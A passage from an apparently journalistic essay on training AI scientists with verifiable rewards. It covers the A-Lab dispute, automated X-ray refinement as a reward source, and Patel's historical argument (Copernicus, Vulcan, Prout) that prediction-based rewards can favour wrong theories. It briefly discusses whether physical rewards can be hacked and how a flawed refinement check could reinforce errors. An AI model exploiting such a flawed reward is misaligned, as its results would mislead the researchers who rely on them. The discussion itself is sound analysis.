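The A-Lab's robots may have worked perfectly while the scientific conclusion was wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues more generally that judging whether an instrument worked and judging whether a scientific claim is valid require different evaluators.

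The dispute also weakens Cubuk's argument that physical rewards are hard to hack. The temperature at which resistance disappears is fairly direct evidence of superconductivity, but a crystal's identity has to be inferred. Periodic's X-ray training takes its reward from Rietveld refinement, the same kind of analysis that the A-Lab's critics found unreliable when automated. If the refinement accepts a wrong crystal, training will reinforce the error. A better procedure could reduce this risk, but a language model alone may not provide one. *AutoXRD* (2026) found that current models were much worse at choosing and carrying out refinement steps than at judging whether to accept a finished result. Its system uses numerical software and fixed checks to determine whether each step is accepted.

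### Theories that take decades to test

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Levine about robot learning, argues in a 2026 essay that the most important scientific advances are poorly suited to verifiable rewards. His main example is the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. Ancient critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. They do, but the shift is so small that nobody measured it until 1838. Copernicus published his version in 1543, and by Patel's account it predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, so a reward for accurate predictions would have favoured the wrong theory.

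A failed prediction doesn't always show which part of a theory is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Patel argues that the two proposals were equally reasonable at the time.

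Better measurements can even count against a good idea. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's was about 35.5, and more precise measurements gave 35.46, which is no closer to a whole number or a simple fraction. Almost a century later, scientists learned that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom. About three-quarters have a weight near 35 and the rest near 37, so the average is near 35.5. A model rewarded for matching the data would have abandoned Prout's idea long before anyone could explain the discrepancy.

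Patel concludes that developers can't easily train a model to make big conceptual breakthroughs, and that AI scientists will need to pursue different ideas stubbornly for a long time. Reinforcement learning may work against this, since it often makes a model's outputs more alike, as it did with the catapult designs. One reader of the essay replied that reinforcement learning's need for a fixed objective is a bigger problem than slowness, because scientists often argue about what the objective should be.

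The best reply to Patel is that much useful research doesn't require a new theory. Laboratories can measure the cost of a protein, the melting temperature of a vaccine component or the critical temperature of a superconductor in days or weeks, and progress on these doesn't depend on settling a dispute between world views. *What would it take for AI to discover penicillin*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that automated laboratories will be good at improving yields but suggests that this is closer to engineering than to science. That may be right, but Patel's argument allows for such work, and making a medicine cheaper is still valuable even if it is engineering.

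Even narrower goals need careful definition. In *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*, Fernholz reports on a competition from Discovered Materials. Its co-founder Advaith Sridhar says materials science problems are harder to specify than mathematics problems, which have a clear yes-or-no answer. The company therefore asked academics to define the problems and the tests for a solution in advance. Before announcing the prizes, it had AI agents from leading laboratories work on each problem for several days, but they made little progress.
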